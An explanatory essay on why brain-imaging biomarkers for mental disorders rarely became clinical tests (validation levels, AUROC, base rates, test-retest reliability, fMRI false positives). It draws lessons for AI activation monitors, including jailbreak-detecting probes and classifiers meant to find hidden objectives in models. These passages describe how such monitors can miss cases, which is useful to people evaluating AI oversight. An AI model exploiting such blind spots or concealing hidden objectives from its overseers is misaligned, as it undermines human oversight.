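# Why brain-imaging biomarkers rarely reached clinical use, and what that implies for AI monitors

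## What must a measurement prove before people can rely on it?

Brain-imaging biomarkers are measurements of the brain's structure or activity that researchers hoped to use to diagnose mental disorders, choose treatments and sometimes detect lies. An early success came in 1976, when Eve Johnstone and colleagues used CT, a form of X-ray scan, to compare eighteen people with schizophrenia and eight healthy people. The patients had larger ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities inside the brain. In *Why doesn’t neuroimaging work in Psychiatry?*, McCutcheon, Jauhar and Pillinger (2025) write that fifty years and thousands of studies after such scans arrived, they have had surprisingly little effect on everyday practice. Patients as a group differ from healthy people, they write, but individuals overlap so much that a scan adds little to a diagnosis.

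Reviews of psychiatric biomarkers have found very few that are ready for clinical use. For the US Department of Veterans Affairs, Sowerby, Landsteiner and colleagues (2026) screened 58,824 search results in *Neuroimaging and neurophysiologic biomarkers for diagnosis and prognosis of depressive disorders*. They kept 441 primary studies, 263 of which had fewer than 100 participants, and judged clinical use "likely premature". An earlier review by Prata and colleagues, described by Jordan, Wild and colleagues (2020) in *Are There Any Biomarkers for Pedophilia and Sexual Child Abuse?*, covered more than 3,200 articles on psychosis biomarkers of all kinds, not only scans. Only one biomarker passed the threshold that Prata's team had set in advance for clinical use. In *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026), the American Psychiatric Association proposed including biomarkers in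 future editions of its diagnostic manual. However, the committee behind the proposal stressed that they are not ready for widespread use, according to KFF Health News in *Psychiatrists’ Use of Biomarkers Could Open a New Window*.

This record is relevant to people who want to monitor AI models because some of them now propose using similar evidence. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that behavioural tests cannot establish that a model has no hidden objectives, and they would add classifiers that read the model's internal activations. As with a brain scan, someone then has to connect the internal measurement to a condition, and the condition to a decision.

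### Biomarkers and the instruments behind them

The usual definitions come from the *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary by the Biomarker Working Group of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). It describes a biomarker as a defined characteristic measured as an indicator of a normal process, a disease process or a response to an exposure or treatment. Blood pressure and the thickness of the brain's cortex are biomarkers, but how a patient feels is not.

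Most of the brain measurements discussed below come from four techniques. Structural MRI uses magnetic fields and radio waves to picture anatomy, such as the volume of a region. Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow local neural activity with a delay of a few seconds. PET tracks a radioactive tracer that binds to a chosen molecule, such as a dopamine receptor. EEG records voltages through electrodes on the scalp. Of the studies that Sowerby and colleagues included, three-quarters used some form of MRI and a fifth used EEG.

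### Three levels of validation

"Does it work?" is really three questions in medicine, and a good answer to one of them is no answer to the next.

A measurement has analytical validity if the instrument measures what its makers intended and gives nearly the same number when another qualified operator repeats the measurement at another site. Even a blood-pressure cuff must be used carefully, because readings change with posture, exercise and whether they are taken at home or in a clinic. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group warns that analytical validation covers technical performance and "is not validation of the item's usefulness".

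Clinical validity concerns the link between the measurement and the condition. To check it, researchers need a reference standard, an independent way to establish the truth, such as an autopsy. Psychiatry has no standard that reliable. Most of the depression studies in the Veterans Affairs review compared scans with a clinician's rating or a structured interview, and researchers cannot easily show that a scan is more accurate than the method they use to judge it. The measurements can also change for many reasons, so researchers may measure cortical thickness very accurately without knowing what it means. According to *The many-to-many problem of endophenotypes in psychiatry*, hydration, starvation and physical exercise can all alter cortical thickness, while heart rate and breathing can alter the fMRI signal.

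Usefulness, which medicine calls clinical utility, is whether people who act on the test get better outcomes than they would without it. (The BEST definition is somewhat looser and also accepts "useful information" about diagnosis or treatment.) A test can fail at this level even when it passes the other two. For example, after a heart attack, patients whose hearts produce more than ten premature beats an hour have a much higher risk of sudden death. Doctors could count these beats, and three drugs could suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trials tested whether using the drugs would save lives. The drugs substantially reduced the premature beats, but markedly more of the treated patients died. The beats had predicted risk correctly, but nobody had shown that reducing them would help.

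Psychiatric imaging has a less obvious version of the same problem. Studies often scan patients before treatment and then look for scan features that correlate with improvement. McCutcheon and colleagues point out that this design mostly finds people who would have got better anyway. A doctor choosing between drug A and drug B needs to know who does better on A than on B. To find out, researchers have to include the scan in a randomised trial.

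### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

Most measurements produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the score counts as an alarm. Sensitivity, or the detection rate, is the share of true cases that the test flags. The false-positive rate is the share of non-cases that it flags. Medical papers usually report specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate. Lowering the threshold catches more cases but also causes more false alarms, so neither rate means much without the other.

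Researchers who want a single figure that does not depend on the threshold usually report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. They vary the threshold across its full range, plot sensitivity against the false-positive rate at each step, and measure the area under the curve. That area equals the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. *Multi-institution encrypted medical imaging AI validation without data sharing* (2021) explains that with an AUROC of 0.90, an X-ray drawn from the diseased group will score higher than one drawn from the healthy group 90% of the time.

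AUROC is convenient, but it covers every threshold, including many that nobody would use, while a user works with only one. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) studied detectors that look for jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training) in a language model's activations. It found cases with a high AUROC but a low detection rate at the chosen threshold. In several of them, the detection rate was well below what it would have been if the scores had followed two ordinary bell curves with the same AUROC.

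### Why a difference between averages does not sort individuals

Most brain-imaging studies made a weaker claim than any of these. They reported that patients differed from healthy people on average. The Veterans Affairs reviewers excluded studies that reported only such differences, because a difference between averages doesn't measure how well a test would diagnose individuals.

Differences between groups are usually measured with Cohen's *d*, the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread within a group. A gap of *d* = 0.2 is borderline statistically significant with about 200 people in each group. With 2,000 in each group, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a billion tries. The evidence that the averages differ is then overwhelming, but the groups overlap exactly as much as before. *The meaning of significant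 mean group differences for biomarker discovery* (Loth, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) reports simulations in which 67% of cases at *d* = 0.2 fell within one standard deviation of the healthy average, compared with 68% of healthy people.

If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, simple arithmetic turns *d* into the test statistics above:

| Gap between group averages (*d*) | AUROC | Cases caught at a 5% false-positive rate |
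|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 13% |
| 1.0 | 0.76 | 26% |
| 1.66 | 0.88 | 51% |
| 2.7 | 0.97 | 85% |

The fourth row shows the gap of 1.66 that Loth and colleagues say a diagnostic test needs to reach 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, which many researchers accept as good enough. At that gap, a user who can tolerate only 5% false positives still misses about half the cases. In autism research, the field they took as their example, the gaps in brain anatomy were far smaller, from 0.13 for the volumes of deep brain structures to 0.21 for cortical thickness. The largest gap, about 1.1, came from psychological tests of how well people infer what others think. More than 95% of the papers left "on average" out of the summary in their abstracts, which made a small group difference read like a trait of every member.

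A small difference between two groups' averages can still hide a minority with very unusual values, and a measurement that identified that minority might be useful. Roughly 30% of autistic people, for example, have raised levels of serotonin in the blood. To find such a subgroup, researchers have to look at the whole distribution rather than compare only the averages.

### How the base rate changes what an alarm means

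Suppose a test does far better than anything in the lower rows of that literature: 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate. Someone applies it to 100,000 cases. How far can they trust an alarm? The answer depends on a quantity outside the test altogether, the base rate, meaning how common the condition is among those tested. The share of alarms that are true is the positive predictive value:

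positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

| Base rate | True cases | True alarms | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 45,000 | 2,500 | about 95% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 900 | 4,950 | about 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 90 | 4,995 | under 2% |

The test has the same sensitivity, false-positive rate and AUROC in all three rows. In the last row, there are so many more healthy cases than sick ones that the 5% of healthy cases wrongly flagged far outnumber the 90% of sick cases correctly flagged.

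An alarm from this test multiplies the odds of the condition by 18, which is its 90% sensitivity divided by its 5% false-positive rate. That turns even odds into 18 to 1, but it turns odds of 1 to 999 into about 1 to 55, so the alarm is still probably false. Better sensitivity would hardly help, because even a test that caught all 100 cases would have a positive predictive value of just under 2%. To make half the alarms true, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate from 5% to about 0.09%.

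Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, doesn't show how many alarms are real. When 1 in 1,000 people has the condition, this test is right 95% of the time, but a rule that never raises an alarm is right 99.9% of the time while missing every patient. A study that recruits equal numbers of patients and healthy volunteers sets its own base rate at 50%, so it can report impressive accuracy that is a poor guide to how many alarms would be real in a clinic.

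The test in the last row can still be useful, because it cuts 100,000 cases to 5,085 and keeps 90 of the 100 that matter. It may be an excellent first screen if a cheap and careful second check is available, but it is a terrible test to use if an alarm leads straight to surgery or an accusation.

### Context of use

Medical regulators approve a biomarker for a specific context of use, which states what it is for, in whom, and under what conditions, rather than approving the measurement in general. The population determines the base rate, and the decision determines how much harm each kind of error does. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group notes that screening healthy people for a rare disease generally calls for few false positives, while avoiding missed cases may matter more when examining people already at high risk of a treatable disease. The same set of scores could be good enough for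 the second use but not the first.

The FDA has a formal procedure, called qualification, for biomarkers that drug developers want to use. In the agency's *Context of Use Transcript*, Shashi Amur of the FDA explains that the level of evidence a biomarker needs depends on its context of use. For example, total kidney volume, measured by imaging, is a qualified biomarker for autosomal dominant polycystic kidney disease, an inherited disorder in which cysts enlarge the kidneys. Developers may combine it with a patient's age and a measure of kidney function to select participants for treatment trials. Using it to diagnose the disease, or to select patients with another kidney disorder, would require a separate case. A developer with limited data can start with a narrow use and ask for a wider one as evidence accumulates.

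The first common deficiency listed in the FDA's *Common Context of Use Deficiencies to Avoid* (2026) is a claim that covers several patient populations and diseases. The agency asks for one use, one well-defined population and one disease per submission. Applicants must also show a benefit over the biomarkers or standard practice already available for a similar use. The qualification programme covers only drug development and rejects proposals about decisions in the clinic, so a qualified biomarker may not be a test that a doctor can order for a patient.

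### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations from labelled examples to predict some property of the text or of the model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that estimate whether a user is asking Google's model for help with a cyberattack. If a probe's score passes a threshold, the system can step in. An activation monitor is a probe combined with a threshold and a response.

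Every statistic in this section applies unchanged to such a monitor, which can also be accurate without being useful. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites a result similar to the heart drug example. A critic, meaning a model that judges another model's work, had an AUROC of 0.94, but acting on its warnings could still lower the task's success rate.

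## Why did brain scans not become tests for mental disorders?

Eve Johnstone's 1976 study of enlarged ventricles helped persuade psychiatrists that schizophrenia was a disorder of the brain. According to McCutcheon and colleagues, PET scans later showed that antipsychotic drugs block dopamine receptors on the cells that receive the signal, whereas the excess dopamine behind hallucinations and delusions comes from the cells that send it. Functional MRI also showed differences in how patients' brains work during mental tasks and at rest.

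*The challenges and promise of neuroimaging in psychiatry*, a 2012 review in *Neuron*, acknowledged that imaging had so far produced no clinically relevant biomarkers for mental disorders. Researchers kept running imaging studies anyway. In *More Alike Than Different*, Winter, Leenings and colleagues (2021) counted more than 1,500 that looked for differences between depressed and healthy people.

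### The American Psychiatric Association's review

Meanwhile, some people were claiming that scans could already diagnose individual patients and guide their treatment. The American Psychiatric Association appointed a workgroup to examine the evidence and published a summary of its review in 2018.

The APA workgroup adapted its standard from a 1998 consensus report on Alzheimer's disease. Under this standard, a diagnostic marker should detect at least 80% of people with a disorder and correctly rule it out in at least 80% of people with another psychiatric or medical disorder. Two independent teams should confirm the result in separate samples. Outside neurocognitive disorders such as dementia, the workgroup found no imaging marker that had reached both figures in two studies, even when the comparison group was healthy.

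Clearing people with other disorders matters because a doctor rarely needs a scan to tell a patient from a healthy volunteer. The doctor usually needs to know which disorder the patient has. *Subcortical volumetric alterations in four major psychiatric disorders*, an analysis of 5,604 people, reports larger ventricles on average in schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and depression. Johnstone's observation has held up well for group averages, but a doctor can't use it to work out which of the three disorders a patient has.

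The workgroup mainly blamed small effect sizes. It hoped that much larger, more rigorous studies would deal with most of the methodological problems.

### How much patients and healthy people overlap

One very large study, *Subcortical brain alterations in major depressive disorder* (Schmaal, Veltman and colleagues, 2015), had already compared 1,728 people with depression and 7,199 without it. The study came from ENIGMA, a consortium that pools brain scans from research groups around the world. Of the nine brain volumes measured, only that of the hippocampus, a structure involved in memory, differed reliably between the groups. It was 1.24% smaller in the patients, an effect size of *d* = 0.14.

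An effect size like this converts directly into an AUROC. Assume that both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, and use that width (the standard deviation) as the unit. Now pick one patient and one healthy person at random. The difference between their scores follows a bell curve of its own. Its centre is *d*, and its standard deviation is √2, because the variances of the two people add up. The AUROC is the chance that this difference falls on the expected side of zero:

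AUROC = Φ(*d* ÷ √2)

Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. For the hippocampus, 0.14 ÷ 1.41 is about 0.10, and Φ(0.10) is about 0.54. Given one person with depression and one without, guessing that the person with the smaller hippocampus is the depressed one would therefore be right about 54% of the time. The two groups' curves share about 94% of their area. They would share about 41% at the gap of 1.66 that an 80% standard requires.

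The hippocampus was even less informative in people in their first episode of depression, for whom a diagnostic test would be most useful. They showed no detectable difference from healthy people. The gap from healthy people was 0.17 in patients with repeated episodes and 0.20 in those who first fell ill by the age of 21. Schmaal and colleagues also detected no link between the volumes and the severity of patients' symptoms at the time. They calculated that a new study would need 802 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the overall difference.

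The psychologists Eiko Fried and Rogier Kievit responded that the result left little hope of using the volumes of brain regions to tell patients from healthy people. Fried and Kievit put the equivalent classification accuracy at 52.6%, according to Winter and colleagues. In *Response to Dr Fried & Dr Kievit, and Dr Malhi et al*, the ENIGMA researchers defended the finding as consistent across patients from the community and from specialist services. They added that earlier claims about other regions, such as the amygdala, had not held up in their much larger sample. They were right that this was worth knowing, but it does not answer Fried and Kievit's objection, which was about classifying individuals.

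A better objection was that ENIGMA had pooled scans and interviews that different teams had collected in different ways, which could have made the difference look smaller than it was. Winter, Leenings and colleagues largely removed that problem in *Quantifying Deviations of Brain Structure and Function in Major Depressive Disorder* (2022), the published version of their earlier preprint. They studied 861 people with current or past depression and 948 healthy people in two German cities, Marburg and Münster. Everyone had the same structured interview, and the two sites matched their scanner settings as closely as the machines allowed.

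For each type of scan, the team searched all the available measures for the one that differed most between the groups, then reported the results for that one. Choosing the best measure this way tends to exaggerate the true difference, so the results are upper bounds. Even so, the groups overlapped by 87% to 95%, and these measures classified people with 54% to 56% accuracy. The largest effect is equivalent to a *d* of about 0.26, or an AUROC of about 0.57. The results were almost the same when the team looked only at patients who were currently depressed, or only at those with chronic depression.

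### Four million models

Perhaps the information lies in a pattern across many regions, which nobody would see by checking them singly. This was a serious possibility. Two measures that are each nearly useless can separate groups well in combination, and by then smaller studies had reported impressive accuracy from machine learning. (Most of those figures did not survive contact with new patients, for reasons that the next section takes up.)

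The same group, Winter, Blanke and colleagues, tested the idea on nearly the same people in *A Systematic Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Biomarkers for Major Depressive Disorder* (2024). They trained and tested 4 million models on 856 patients and 945 healthy people, using brain anatomy, the wiring between regions, and brain activity both at rest and while people matched pictures of emotional faces. They tried several standard types of algorithm, including logistic regression and random forests, with many settings for each. To avoid overstating accuracy, they held back a tenth of the participants, chose the settings using the rest, and then tested the result on those held back. They did this ten times, holding back a different tenth each time.

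Average accuracy ranged from 48.1% to 62.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. Combining different types of scan did not improve accuracy, and neither did using separate models for men and women or for patients who were still ill. The models correctly classified severely depressed patients somewhat more often than mildly depressed ones, which suggests they had picked up a real signal, but the relationship with severity was weak.

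Two questionnaires, one on childhood maltreatment and one on social support, did better than the scans. Winter and colleagues report about 70% accuracy for each in the preprint. The comparison somewhat favors the questionnaires, since depressed people may remember their childhoods and judge their friendships more bleakly, but that would matter little to a doctor choosing between the two. Jollans and Whelan (2018), in *Neuromarkers for Mental Disorders*, put the cost of brain imaging at roughly €750 an hour and argue that a marker is useful only if it improves on what clinicians can already do without it.

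Winter's team did not try deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind modern AI. They cite evidence that simpler models match it on brain scans in samples of up to about 10,000 people, so deep learning on a much larger dataset might still yield a better test. The study does show fairly convincingly that choosing a different standard algorithm would not have turned ordinary scans into a good depression test.

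### Diagnoses as a reference standard

All these studies treated the clinical diagnosis as correct. For depression, the American diagnostic manual requires at least five symptoms from a list of nine, and one of the five must be low mood or loss of interest. There are 227 combinations of symptoms that qualify, and two people can receive the same diagnosis with only one symptom in common.

Clinicians don't always agree on a diagnosis. Winter and colleagues cite a published estimate of 0.28 for agreement between clinicians who diagnose depression, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They then estimated how much such unreliable labels could have lowered their models' accuracy. The standard correction divides the observed correlation between prediction and diagnosis by the square root of the reliability. Their best model of connections between brain regions had an accuracy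 of 61.5%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.23. Dividing by √0.28 gives about 0.43, which converts back to an accuracy of about 72%, still below 80%. Even the 72% is probably too high, because 0.28 is the low end of the published estimates and the team used structured interviews to make their own diagnoses more consistent.

The correction assumes that depression is one condition and that clinicians sometimes misjudge who has it. A deeper problem arises if the label covers several conditions. Saggar and Uddin (2019), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Psychiatric Neuroimaging to Ground Diagnosis in Biology*, point out that different biological mechanisms may produce the same cluster of symptoms. People with the same diagnosis may then share no single brain pattern for a classifier to find. Saggar and Uddin contrast this with type 2 diabetes, which also has complicated causes but is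 diagnosed largely from a blood measurement, haemoglobin A1c. Doctors also use that measurement to manage the disease and see whether a treatment is working.

The reference standard also limits what a scan can be shown to do. If a scan detected a real disease process in some people whom the interview had classed as healthy, researchers scoring it against the interview would count those detections as false positives. A scan can get a perfect score only by agreeing with the interview in every case, and a doctor can get the same answer by interviewing the patient.

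In principle, a model can become more accurate than the labels it was trained on, if the errors in those labels are random and there are enough labels for the errors to average out. But researchers would need another reference standard to show that the model was more accurate. And if one diagnosis covers several illnesses, the errors are not random.

Many researchers therefore wanted to rebuild the categories from biology. In 2008 the US National Institute of Mental Health launched the Research Domain Criteria project, which encourages researchers to study basic functions of the mind and brain across the usual diagnoses. Jollans and Whelan warn that researchers may be unable to find useful brain markers while they keep to the present categories. But if symptoms map poorly onto biology, they cannot confirm that a proposed biological subtype is real, and Saggar and Uddin suggest checking new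 categories against treatment outcomes or performance on mental tasks instead. The best-known attempt so far divided depression into four subtypes by patterns of brain connectivity, but an independent team could not reproduce it, according to Tsouka, Gkolfaki and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging and Electroencephalography in Psychiatric Disease Diagnosis*.

There may also be no distinctive lesion to find. McCutcheon and colleagues suggest that much mental illness may be closer to a software problem, a fault in how otherwise intact brain tissue learns and draws inferences. If so, most patients would have nothing comparable to the protein plaques of Alzheimer's disease. Scans might still detect the faulty processing, but probably only if researchers also had a good model of what the brain was computing.

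### Scanning the same person twice

A measurement is of little use for assessing a person if it changes a lot when repeated on the same person. Researchers usually express its consistency, called test-retest reliability, as an intraclass correlation. This is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people, rather than from noise or change between sessions. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.4 is poor and 0.75 or more is excellent.

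Maxwell Elliott and colleagues (2020) pooled evidence on the reliability of task fMRI, in which researchers measure the brain's response while people do something in the scanner, such as matching faces. They found an average reliability of 0.397 across 90 studies, according to *Test–retest reliability of approach‐avoidance conflict decision‐making during functional magnetic resonance imaging*. They also looked at people who had done a social task twice, some months apart, for the Human Connectome Project, a large brain-mapping study. Reliability on that task ranged from about 0.13 to 0.37 depending on the brain region, according to *Investigating the neural substrates of Antagonistic Externalizing and social-cognitive Theory of Mind*.

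Other estimates are slightly higher. *The YOUth cohort study* cites an older analysis of 13 studies with an average reliability of 0.50, and in its own participants, responses to an emotion task reached 0.54 or 0.64 depending on the comparison. In a task that required people to hold back a response, their behaviour was more reliable (0.85) than the scans of their brain activity (0.44 to 0.52).

Brain scans did not become tests partly because most of these tasks were never meant to tell people apart. An experimenter who wants to know which region responds to frightened faces prefers a task that produces the same response in everyone, which leaves little to distinguish one person from another. An fMRI result is also usually the activity in one condition minus the activity in a control condition. Subtracting two similar numbers makes the problem worse because it removes much of what is stable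 about a person while keeping the noise from both. *Reliability of the fMRI-based assessment of self-evaluation* found good reliability for the separate conditions in some brain areas, but poor reliability for the difference between thinking about oneself and thinking about other people. The same paper notes that Elliott's team could not explain the low figures by the type of task, its length or the time between scans.

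A reliability of 0.397 severely limits what a scan can show about a single patient. If a patient's true response were exactly average, random error alone would spread 95 out of 100 scan results across a range of about 1.5 standard deviations either side of the average. About 87% of the population's scores fall inside that range.

Unreliability also shrinks the observed gap between groups, because noise widens both bell curves without moving their centres. The observed *d* is the true *d* multiplied by the square root of the reliability, which is about 0.63 here. A true gap of 1.66, enough for the 80% standard, would appear as about 1.05, and the AUROC would fall from 0.88 to about 0.77. Researchers can reduce this effect by scanning people repeatedly, as Saggar and Uddin recommend. If the errors in each scan are independent, averaging five scans would raise the reliability from 0.397 to about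 0.77. But five sessions cost five times as much and are demanding for someone who is severely ill.

As far as anyone can tell, better scanning would not have made the depression models accurate enough for clinical use. When Winter and colleagues assumed that their best type of scan had a reliability of only 0.5 and corrected for this, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 66.3%. They also found that more reliable types of scan did not tend to classify patients better.

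### Who improves, and who improves on this drug

Many researchers now think that diagnosis was the wrong target and that scans would be more useful for choosing a treatment. But McCutcheon and colleagues warn that the usual study mostly identifies people who were going to get better anyway.

An invented example shows why that is no help with the choice. Suppose half of all patients have scan pattern X and half have pattern Y, and a study of drug A finds that 60% of the X patients improve but only 40% of the Y patients. The scan predicts improvement. Whether it should affect the prescription depends on what would have happened on drug B, which the study never tested:

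| Share of patients who improve | Pattern X | Pattern Y |
|---|---|---|
| On drug A | 60% | 40% |
| On drug B, if the scan only shows who tends to recover | 60% | 40% |
| On drug B, if the scan shows which drug suits whom | 45% | 55% |

In the first case for drug B, each patient has the same chance of improving on either drug, so it doesn't matter which one the doctor chooses. In the second, giving A to the X patients and B to the Y patients would raise the overall improvement rate from 50% to 57.5%. The original study's results would be the same in both cases.

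Comparing a study of drug A with a separate study of drug B would not show whether the scan pattern predicts which drug works better. Doctors often keep one drug for people who have already failed on another, so the two groups of patients may differ from the start. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets which drug, so if A's advantage over B differs between X and Y patients, the difference can be attributed to the scan pattern or whatever goes with it. But detecting that kind of difference takes about four times as many patients as detecting an overall drug effect of the same size, because researchers must compare four smaller groups instead of two.

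Researchers have known the right design for some time. *Brain imaging predictors and the international study to predict optimized treatment* (Grieve, Korgaonkar and colleagues, 2013) described the plan for a randomised depression trial that would look for such predictors in brain scans. Yet in 2025 McCutcheon and colleagues were still urging researchers to adopt that design.

### Clinics that did not wait

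Some private clinics began selling brain scans as part of a psychiatric evaluation anyway. They mostly use SPECT, in which a camera follows a radioactive tracer through the body, and they suggest that it can provide objective and reliable diagnoses. According to *Neuroimaging in psychiatry* (2019), an article in *Current Psychiatry*, this use has no empirical support. The scans expose patients to radiation and can draw them away from treatments that work. They also turn up harmless oddities, unrelated to the symptoms, that can frighten patients and their families. The accepted use of imaging in psychiatry is to rule out a tumour, an infection or some other neurological disease that looks like a mental disorder.

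Patients may get different diagnoses and conflicting advice from different clinicians, so they understandably buy scans that seem able to settle the disagreement. The clinic's staff may also sincerely believe in the scans. If they scan and treat everyone and see many patients recover, they will have plenty of success stories, but they won't know how those patients would have done without the scan.

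In *Functional Neuroimaging in Psychiatry*, clinicians who use functional imaging replied to the American Psychiatric Association's review. They suggested that the association was afraid to give up its symptom-based categories and learn a new way to diagnose. Their criticism of the categories is largely fair, and many of the researchers above share it. But flaws in the categories are not evidence that a particular scan is better, and they make it harder to test whether it is.

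### The case for carrying on

The more persuasive optimists do not claim that scans can diagnose anyone today. In *Opportunities for use of neuroimaging in de-risking drug development*, Etkin, Powell and Savitz (2024), writing from the company Alto Neuroscience, accept that imaging has had little effect on clinical care or psychiatric drug development. They propose measuring a new drug's effects on the brain early on to find the right dose and the right condition to treat, then using brain measurements in later trials to help match drugs to patients.

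The early part of this plan is well supported. McCutcheon and colleagues agree that imaging already helps drug developers confirm that a compound reaches its target and work out how much of it occupies the receptors. Overlap between individuals is much less of a problem here, because a developer choosing a dose for a trial mainly needs to know what the drug does on average. Matching drugs to patients is harder, because it faces all the difficulties of individual prediction and needs the large randomised trials described above.

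In late 2026, the field's hopes still rest mainly on those trials. In September, Khalsa, Barch and colleagues (2026) set out a roadmap for "precision clinical trials" in *Toward actionable biomarkers in psychiatry*, written on behalf of the American College of Neuropsychopharmacology. The signatories include Etkin and staff of the National Institute of Mental Health and the FDA. For diagnosis, little has changed since 2018. Tsouka and colleagues reviewed studies published up to February 2026 and concluded that neither fMRI nor EEG alone is sensitive and specific enough to diagnose an individual patient.

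## Why did reported accuracy fall when scans were tested on new people?

Small studies had often reported far better accuracy than the 62% that Winter and colleagues got from their best depression models. Few of those researchers were dishonest. Every set of scans contains some real differences between people, plus noise from those particular people, the scanner and the day. When researchers try many analyses and keep the most successful one, they are partly choosing the one that best fits the noise. The advantage this gives disappears when the analysis is tested on new people, because the noise in their scans is different.

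Some of the studies below looked for active brain regions or correlations with personality, and did not try to diagnose anyone. They matter because researchers used findings like these to decide which measurements might make a good test.

### Thousands of tests and a dead salmon

An fMRI image consists of small blocks called voxels, and the usual analysis runs a separate statistical test on each one. At a threshold of p < 0.001, a voxel with no real response has a one in a thousand chance of passing. An image can contain 130,000 voxels, so about 130 would pass by chance even if none had a real response.

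In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues showed that testing thousands of voxels can produce false positives. They scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it what the people were feeling. With no correction for the number of tests, 16 of 8,064 voxels appeared active, including a cluster inside the brain cavity. The team then applied two standard corrections for multiple comparisons, which require stronger evidence when there are more tests. No voxel passed, even when the team relaxed the corrected threshold from 5% to 25%.

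People often misread the salmon result as proof that fMRI is unreliable. The false result disappeared under corrections that every major analysis package already offered. In *Go Figure*, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) scanned another dead fish and again found clusters before correction and none after. They partly blame the misreading on the original paper's only picture, which shows the uncorrected result.

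Bennett told Live Science, in *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*, that he was addressing "the minority of researchers who report uncorrected statistics". It was a large minority. In a later article with the same title as the poster, Bennett and colleagues found that 143 of 490 fMRI studies from 2008 in five journals had reported uncorrected statistics. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* found no formal correction in 41% of 241 studies from 2007 to 2012. More recently, Jajcay, Tomeček and colleagues (2026), in *Replication challenges in linking personality to resting-state functional connectomics*, used their repeat of an earlier personality study to illustrate the problem of uncorrected statistics again.

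The salmon scan is an example of a null control, in which researchers run their usual analysis where no real effect can exist and check whether it still detects one. This takes little effort and is very informative, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a version of it for research on probes.

### Choosing voxels and measuring them with the same data

Correcting for multiple comparisons limits how many false findings get through. It doesn't stop researchers from exaggerating the size of the ones that do.

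In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) questioned studies that reported correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and personality. One study reported a correlation of 0.96 between proneness to anxiety and activity in a single region. Both measurements were too inconsistent for correlations that high. Vul and colleagues estimated that personality questionnaires rarely have a reliability above 0.8, and that fMRI rarely exceeds 0.7. At those reliabilities, the expected correlation would be √(0.8 × 0.7), or just under 0.75, even if the trait and the brain activity matched perfectly.

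"Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition" surveyed the researchers behind 55 papers about how they had calculated their correlations, and 53 replied. In 28 cases, the researchers had computed a separate correlation for every voxel, kept the voxels where it was high, and then used the same data to report the correlation in those voxels. These studies accounted for most of the implausibly high correlations.

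Vul's team showed the effect of this procedure by simulating 1,000 experiments on random numbers, each with 10 people and 10,000 voxels. With so few people, a voxel needs a correlation above 0.7 with the personality score to pass the threshold they set, and dozens of voxels in each experiment will pass by chance. Averaging those voxels raises the correlation further, because it cancels out most of the noise unrelated to the score and keeps the noise that happens to follow it. The simulations produced very high correlations and even a convincing scatter plot.

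The same mistake can create an apparent difference between groups. One study reported that activity in the insula, a region deep in the brain's folds, correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men but −0.03 in women. The researchers had picked that spot because it correlated with jealousy in men, so only the men's figure was inflated.

Researchers can avoid this by choosing the voxels without looking at the personality scores, or by choosing them using half of the scans and measuring the correlation in the other half.

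Yarkoni (2009) agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated but mainly blamed small samples combined with strict thresholds. In a study of 25 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.6 to pass p < 0.001. If the true correlation is 0.2, any study that detects it will report a figure at least about three times too high. In both explanations, researchers report a correlation only because it was large, and it would shrink if measured again in new people.

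### Faulty defaults in the software

Many researchers did correct for multiple comparisons and still got too many false findings, because the correction was wrong. A popular method looks for clusters of neighbouring active voxels and tests whether each cluster is bigger than chance would produce. The size expected by chance depends on how similar neighbouring voxels are when nothing is happening, and the standard software relied on a wrong assumption about that similarity.

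In *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015) ran a large null control. They drew small groups at random from resting-state scans of 396 healthy people and compared the groups with each other. They also made up task timings and looked for responses to tasks that nobody had performed. A method with a 5% error rate should have found an effect in about 5% of these analyses, but the cluster method found one in up to 60%.

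The worst results came from a loose threshold (p < 0.01) for deciding which voxels could join a cluster. This was the default in FSL, one of the three most common packages. A stricter threshold of 0.001 worked much better, except when researchers combined it with the popular rule of thumb that any cluster of about ten voxels counts. With most of the software, that rule gave a 50% to 90% chance of at least one false cluster.

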